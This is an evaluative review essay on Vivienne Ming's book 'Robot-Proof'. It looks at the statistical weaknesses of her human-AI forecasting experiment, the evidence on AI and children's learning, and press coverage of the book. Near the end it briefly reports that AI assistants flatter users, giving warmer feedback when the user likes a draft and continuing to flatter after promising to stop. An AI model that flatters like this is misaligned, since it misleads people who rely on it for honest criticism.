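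Ming sometimes describes the results more strongly than her figures allow. She writes in the paper's summary that people who deferred to the model matched it, but these automators made nearly twice the error of the models alone. They did worse than even the weakest model, Llama 3.1, which had an error of 7.1, and this is hard to explain if they mostly copied answers. She told Worth that automators did worse with AI than without it, but they did better than the people who had no AI. She also writes that cyborgs "matched or exceeded" the market, and told The Model Health Show that they beat it, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

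The cyborgs scored better than the best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, which both got 4.6. But Ming calls the cyborgs' accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the strongest models, and even their lead over the average of the four models was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

### Nine cyborgs, or three teams?

The cyborg result comes from only nine people, and it may be weaker evidence than that number suggests. Teammates discussed the same ten questions with the same model, so their scores are not independent. The group sizes, 24, 9 and 9, are all divisible by three, as they would be if everyone in each three-person team fell into the same style. If so, the cyborg result comes from three teams. Ming doesn't report the breakdown by team.

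Ming also sorted people afterwards, using notes on how they had worked, and doesn't say whether the sorter already knew their scores. If so, a good score could have made the sorter more likely to see a conversation as productive arguing.

The scores are strangely close together. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of less than 1 point among the 35 people without AI. Yet luck alone would make the score of someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, vary by about 8 points from one set of ten questions to another. Luck would matter less if nearly every question had the expected outcome, but then all 35 people would have needed almost exactly the same level of confidence. Ming lists the low variation as a limitation but doesn't explain it.

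She also excluded one person whose score was −0.005. A squared number can't be negative, so that score was recorded or calculated incorrectly, and the same error could have affected other scores.

Readers raised different objections when the experiment drew press attention in the spring. One Slashdot commenter complained that the people without AI seemed to have answered without looking anything up, and wanted them to be allowed a quick web search with no AI results. Others pointed out that Polymarket is made up mostly of human forecasters, some of whom may have inside information. The first complaint matters more for Ming's argument, because without a group that could search, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from working with AI and how much from having access to information. Ming also doesn't say whether participants could look up Polymarket's public prices, which a team could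 have copied to score well.

### Does the person matter more than the model?

Ming gave all participants reasoning tests and character questionnaires. Among people with AI, those better at perspective-taking made smaller errors (r = −0.32, p = 0.04). Curiosity (−0.26) and intellectual humility (−0.25) were also associated with smaller errors, but not significantly, and general cognitive ability (−0.10) was barely correlated with error. The p-value is calculated as if all 42 people's results were independent. If teammates' results were perfectly correlated, there would be only 14 independent results, and a correlation of −0.32 would not be statistically significant (p of about 0.26).

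The cyborgs stood out much more, scoring 4.1 standard deviations above the other AI users in intellectual humility, about twice the height gap between men and women. Differences that large are very rare in character questionnaires, so this one needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The cyborgs also scored 1.7 standard deviations higher on general cognitive ability, which is hard to reconcile with Ming's conclusion that raw ability didn't decide who succeeded with AI.

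The traits also predicted accuracy without AI, and more consistently. Among people working alone, intellectual humility had a correlation of −0.66 with error, and the other traits she reports had correlations near −0.45. So the experiment gives some reason to value these traits in general, but little reason to think they matter only, or especially, for using AI.

Ming's other main claim, made to UC San Diego Today and repeated in Fortune's *AI's cyborg problem* (2026), is that it made no difference whether people used a leading model or a small open one. The paper doesn't break down the human-AI teams' scores by model, and with 14 teams spread over four models, such a breakdown would show very little. Ming herself told Info-Tech that "people did better with better AI", though she thought the human side mattered more.

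### The model that never gives answers

Another 30 people, in ten teams, worked with Socrates, a small open model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Of these people, 30% became cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study. They scored 4.2, forecasting almost as well as the other cyborgs. Would-be automators had no answers to copy and scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Almost everyone disliked Socrates, with satisfaction between 1 and 2 out of 10.

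Ming told UC San Diego Today that "twice as many" people became cyborgs with Socrates. In the paper's figures, the share was only 1.4 times as large: nine of 30 people with Socrates, against nine of 42 in the comparison group. If whole teams shared a style, that is three teams in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Accounts also differ on the share of cyborgs. Ming told UC San Diego Today that about 10% of the Berkeley students were cyborgs, the Wall Street Journal essay gives 5% to 10% of teams, and she told Worth 5%. Fortune presents 5% to 10% as her estimate for the general population. That share could well be lower than among volunteers from a university town, but this doesn't explain why the figure for the experiment itself is half of what the paper reports.

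Ming's claim that automators switch their brains off comes from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Automators had 43% less activity in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms, than people who worked without AI. She told Fortune that this was like going from a hard maths problem to watching TV. But only seven people wore the EEG headset, and Ming writes that researchers dispute whether gamma activity measures engagement. Tense muscles in the jaw and scalp also produce signals in this range. In interviews, Ming has used these results to warn about dementia, but recordings of seven people during one task can't support that warning.

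In the paper, Ming is much more cautious. She calls the experiment a pilot, says that comparisons between styles are descriptive and not causal, and is preparing a larger replication. She plans to define the styles in advance, fix when people forecast relative to the market, and, where feasible, assign people to a style instead of letting them adopt their own. Parents need that last change because nobody yet knows whether the cyborgs did well because they argued with the AI, or whether people who would have done well anyway tend to argue with it.

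Even a successful replication would leave two gaps. No children took part, and a child may not know enough about a subject to notice when an AI is wrong. The experiment measured the accuracy of forecasts, not whether anyone learned from making them.

### Newer work on forecasting

The models in Ming's experiment are already old, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best AI forecasters and the best humans too close to tell apart. An AI had come third in that spring's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. On the current trend, AIs will be well ahead within a year, and cyborgs may then have less to add. In chess, people working with computers beat computers alone for some years, until the programs became so strong that human help stopped being useful.

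A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one's forecasts if it makes different mistakes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model had 25% more error than those forecasts, but combining its forecasts with them still cut the error by 3.35%.

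Their method moves the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's. If the market forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%, moving a fifth of the way gives 67%. This helps only if the model tends to differ from the existing forecast in the direction of the truth. When the researchers showed the model the existing forecast first, the benefit roughly halved, presumably because the model's answer then added less independent information.

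By the same logic, Ming's advice might work better if children wrote down an answer first, as she says, but kept it from the AI until the AI had given its own. Otherwise the AI may just agree with them, which is how validators go wrong. This is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, because Tiwari and colleagues studied models, not children.

Other evidence supports combining people with AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and trading programs bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Markets with both people and programs mostly matched or beat markets with programs alone, except in marketing and education. However, the people came from the relevant disciplines, so they had knowledge that most schoolchildren lack.

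### What AI does to learning

Ming's "golden rule" for AI tutors is that if they ever give students the answer, the students never learn anything. She told Info-Tech that only tutors that never give answers are better than having no AI. The evidence supports a weaker version of this rule. In the Turkish trial, students who used a second chatbot, which gave teacher-designed hints, avoided the later drop in scores but did no better than students without AI. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor that led them through problems step by step as from an active-learning class.

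The broadest check is a Stanford review from November 2026, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). The reviewers found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. The full collection held 1,686 papers, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported for Education Week that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

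The March edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), also found that students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they no longer had it. So a parent who wants to know whether AI is helping should look at what the child can do without it.

More enthusiastic summaries should be read with caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in the research syntheses on AI in education, all of which had reached favourable conclusions. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the effects of AI can differ with a child's age and the skill they are developing.

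Some schools are restricting AI without waiting for better evidence. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students.

Much of Ming's advice works under either ban, since a child needs no AI to attempt a problem first, and a parent can still argue with a chatbot at home. Young children need the basics before they can catch an AI's mistakes, so a school ban probably does them little harm. A ban is harder to defend for a 16-year-old in Los Angeles, who can still get answers from a phone at home but can't practise questioning them with a teacher.

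## How reviewers received the book

Few people have reviewed *Robot-Proof*, and nobody seems to have examined its advice to parents in detail. Brian Clegg, a British science writer, gave the book four stars out of five in April 2026. Bob Morris, who reviews business books on his own website, wrote about it warmly. Most of the other coverage comes from Ming, her interviewers or her publisher.

| Kind of coverage | Number | Who or where |
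| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reviews | 2 | Clegg, Morris |
| Endorsements of the book | 3 | Paul Daugherty, Paul Donovan, Aneesh Raman |
| Interviews | 10 | Among them Kalb, Worth, McGrath and Kawasaki |
| Magazine features | 1 | Fortune |
| Articles by Ming | 2 | The Wall Street Journal, CNBC |
| Published excerpts | 1 | Ming, adapted from the book |

No review seems to have appeared in *Kirkus Reviews*, *Publishers Weekly*, *Library Journal* or *Booklist*, the American magazines that help booksellers and librarians decide what to buy. Education journals don't seem to have covered the book either. These publications skip many business books, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence about the book's quality, but it leaves parents without an opinion from a specialist in child development.

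The Financial Times is the only national newspaper that may have reviewed the book. AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, summarises Ming's argument and credits the newspaper. The summary contains no verdict on the book, so the original could be a review or a feature. It also mentions Ming's proposal for "data trusts", which the other coverage mostly ignores. These are legal arrangements for pooling data that would otherwise stay inside companies, so that researchers can use it to study education and work. They might help outsiders check Ming's findings from her own hiring data, which is difficult now.

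A search for reviews also turns up pieces that are not reviews of Ming's book. Times Higher Education reviewed a different *Robot-Proof*, Joseph Aoun's 2017 book about universities. Ming's company, Socos Labs, promotes a Financial Times interview by Rana Foroohar that came out years before Ming's book. In May 2026, Goodreads had three ratings of Ming's book but only one written review, which was Clegg's again.

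Morris mostly lists the book's topics and quotes from it, without criticizing it. He adds his own argument that employees want above all to feel appreciated and that only a human can give them that. The evidence partly supports him. In 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues found that people felt more "heard" by AI-written replies than by replies from other people, but the effect weakened when they learned that an AI had written the reply.

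Morris also compares Ming's message to a line about people who cannot "learn, unlearn, and relearn", which he attributes to Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). That wording is a popular paraphrase. In *Future Shock*, Toffler quotes the psychologist Herbert Gerjuoy, who said that tomorrow's illiterate will be the man who "has not learned how to learn". This is very close to Ming's definition of meta-learning, so educators have been hearing this advice for more than 50 years.

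### Will anyone follow the advice?

Clegg doubts that most organisations will listen this time. He calls the book important and admires Ming's analysis of work, especially her case against the three lazy strategies for employers. He also agrees that AI can improve creative work when people use it as part of that work, and finds that it helps him this way as a freelance.

But he notes that the book is "littered with examples" of tools Ming provided that people didn't use, including some meant to make teachers more creative and effective. He can't see many big businesses adopting her approach, and expects most organisations to follow one of the three strategies instead.

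Ming has made much the same observation. She told Kalb that people never use her products as she expected, and that most choose whatever is easiest, even if it leaves them worse off. She told Kawasaki, "what you can do is amazing, but what happens most often is alarming."

Ming gives conflicting answers to the problem. In the excerpt, she puts the burden on institutions, but she told Kalb that the choice belongs to readers, "not to regulators or AI companies". She doesn't explain in either answer why a school that ignored her last tool would adopt the next one.

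Clegg's doubt applies to more than Ming's inventions. In a 2024 article, the education writer Laurence Holt looked at studies of popular online maths programmes. The good results came from the roughly 5% of students who used the programmes as much as the developers recommended. A tool with good study results can therefore do very little for a school as a whole.

This objection matters less to parents, who don't need an organisation's permission to try something at home. But they will be tempted by the easy option too. Few parents used Muse, and almost everyone disliked the model that withheld answers. Parents may do best to start with the suggestions that take the least effort. Questioning the satnav's route, for example, fits into a drive the family is already making, while a failure diary needs someone to remember it.

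### Can people learn to be creative?

Clegg, who used to run a consultancy that taught creativity to businesses, accepts Ming's claim that people can develop it, but he thinks she underrates talent. When he managed a team of programmers, some were much more productive than others "in a way that could not be retro-fitted".

Ming told Kalb that the cyborgs in her experiment "were not special". She said they had developed particular capacities, such as asking what they might be missing, and that adults can teach, model and reward these. Her own figures give Clegg some support, because they suggest the cyborgs were fairly unusual. If scores for general cognitive ability followed a normal distribution, the cyborgs' lead would put the average cyborg above about 95% of the other AI users.

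Clegg and Ming disagree less than they seem to. Clegg is describing adults who were already professional programmers, and Ming thinks cognitive skills are hardest to change after early childhood. Training could also make everyone more creative without closing the gap between the most creative people and the rest.

The evidence on creativity training fits this middle position. In 2024 Ut Na Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues pooled 169 studies and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations, which fell to about 0.3 when they corrected for publication bias. The corrected gain would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, which is useful but wouldn't make an average programmer one of Clegg's best.

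### An unnamed method and a divisive style

Clegg says little about raising children. He likes the idea of using AI to build creativity, "particularly when looking at children", but is "slightly unsure" about at least one approach that he says "has raised some academic concerns". He doesn't name the approach or explain the concerns, so neither parents nor Ming can respond to the warning.

He didn't enjoy the writing and thinks Ming tries too hard to be funny. He also tires of her stories about people who think she is wonderful and want to recruit her for senior jobs, and about others whom she makes out to be stupid. He asks whether she shouldn't be improving their creative viewpoints.

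Ming doesn't seem to have answered this complaint, although she told Kalb that the book is "part memoir, part science, part provocation", which explains why it has so many stories. Other readers like the style. Kawasaki, who says he reads about 75 books a year, told her she had the best footnotes of any guest on his podcast.

In a representative footnote from the excerpt, Ming apologises for the word "craftsman", says she looked for a better one, and concludes that every so often "I'd rather look good than feel good". Parents who find this charming will probably enjoy the book more than Clegg did.

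### The endorsements

Wiley, the publisher, prints three endorsements of the book, none of which mentions children. Paul Daugherty, a former chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, calls it "an essential survival guide". Paul Donovan, the chief economist at the bank UBS, praises its "direct language and humor", nearly the opposite of Clegg's reaction. Aneesh Raman, the chief economic opportunity officer at LinkedIn, says that Ming shows what humans can do.

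Two of the endorsers have written books on the same subject. Daugherty co-wrote *Human + Machine*, which also argues for pairing people with AI. Raman's *Open to Work*, written with LinkedIn's chief executive, was due out on 31 March (Publishers Weekly, 2025), two weeks after Ming's book. Authors often endorse books they already agree with, so their praise is weak evidence that the argument is right. Wiley doesn't say whether Ming has worked for any of the endorsers' companies.

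Wiley also quotes Mark Minevich, who called Ming "a force in AI unlike any we have seen before" in Forbes. His praise is for Ming, so parents can't learn much about the book from it.

### What the press picked up

Ming's forecasting experiment attracted more attention than anything she says about children. She described it in her Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot excerpted in April. In the essay, she also accused the AI industry of largely failing to ask whether its products build human capacity or consume it, and called for new benchmarks that test people and AI together.

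Besides criticising the experiment, Slashdot's commenters questioned the worry behind it. One pointed out that Plato has Socrates argue that reading makes people forgetful. Ming addressed this kind of comparison in her interview with UC San Diego Today. A calculator takes over one low-level step and leaves people to think about the rest, she said, but AI agents will do the whole task. Her distinction gives good reason to worry about children who hand over whole assignments, but less reason to worry about a child who asks AI for help with one step.

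Another commenter made the more practical complaint that chatbots told to stop flattering the user apologise, promise to do better and then carry on as before. This could be a problem for the Nemesis prompt, which depends on honest criticism. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they liked it. So a child who wants a frank opinion should probably not say how they feel about the draft.

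Fortune's sympathetic feature, published in May, was written by Nick Lichtenberg, an editor there with a personal interest in the subject. The Wall Street Journal had just reported how he used AI in his work, and strangers had called him lazy. He writes that Ming finally gave him a framework for understanding the reaction. In her framework, the people who work most closely with AI can be the rare successes, which probably appealed to him. But his methods include prompting AI for drafts, while Ming writes her own drafts and then asks AI to attack them.

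The Wall Street Journal essay and the Fortune article both came out before Ming published her paper in July, so readers at the time had to rely on her description and couldn't see that the impressive result came from nine people.

Other interviewers were more interested in hiring. Rita McGrath, who teaches strategy at Columbia Business School and calls herself a "fan girl" of Ming, concentrates on the hiring data, the three kinds of AI user and productive friction. She mistakenly places Ming's research at Guild, an education benefits company, instead of Gild, the hiring company where Ming worked.

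McGrath also mentions a recent paper, since replicated, which found that people who get the most from AI are unusually good at perspective-taking. She doesn't name it, but it is probably a 2025 study of 667 people by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, which found that people with this skill performed better when working with AI but not when working alone. The study supports Ming's claim more strongly than her own, much smaller experiment does.

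In *AI And The Future Of Work*, Duncan (2026) interviewed Ming for Forbes about what employers measure and whom they hire. Ming called agentic AI a "how" machine, a new label for her argument that AI can learn any routine skill.

In September, Kawasaki's podcast covered practical advice, including the Nemesis prompt and the failure resume. Kawasaki said he couldn't recall a single MRI study in the book. Ming replied that while writing it she had focused on hard lessons from her work as a scientist and entrepreneur.

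### Less notice for the advice on children

Reviewers paid much less attention to the advice on children than to the claims about work and AI use. Morris lists the chapter on children among the book's topics but doesn't discuss it. Lichtenberg mentions children when reporting Ming's claim that the cyborgs' traits, measured in childhood, predict lifetime earnings and death rates.

UC San Diego Today asked Ming for advice to parents and teachers, but only in the last of seven questions, and the interviewer worked for the university where Ming had studied. Most of the other coverage aimed at parents came from Ming herself, in her CNBC article and a library talk named after the chapter.

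The book's contents and marketing probably explain much of this. Chapter 11 takes up about 6% of the main text, and Late Knight Books, an online bookshop, lists the book under business and leadership. Reviewers of parenting books may never have come across it.
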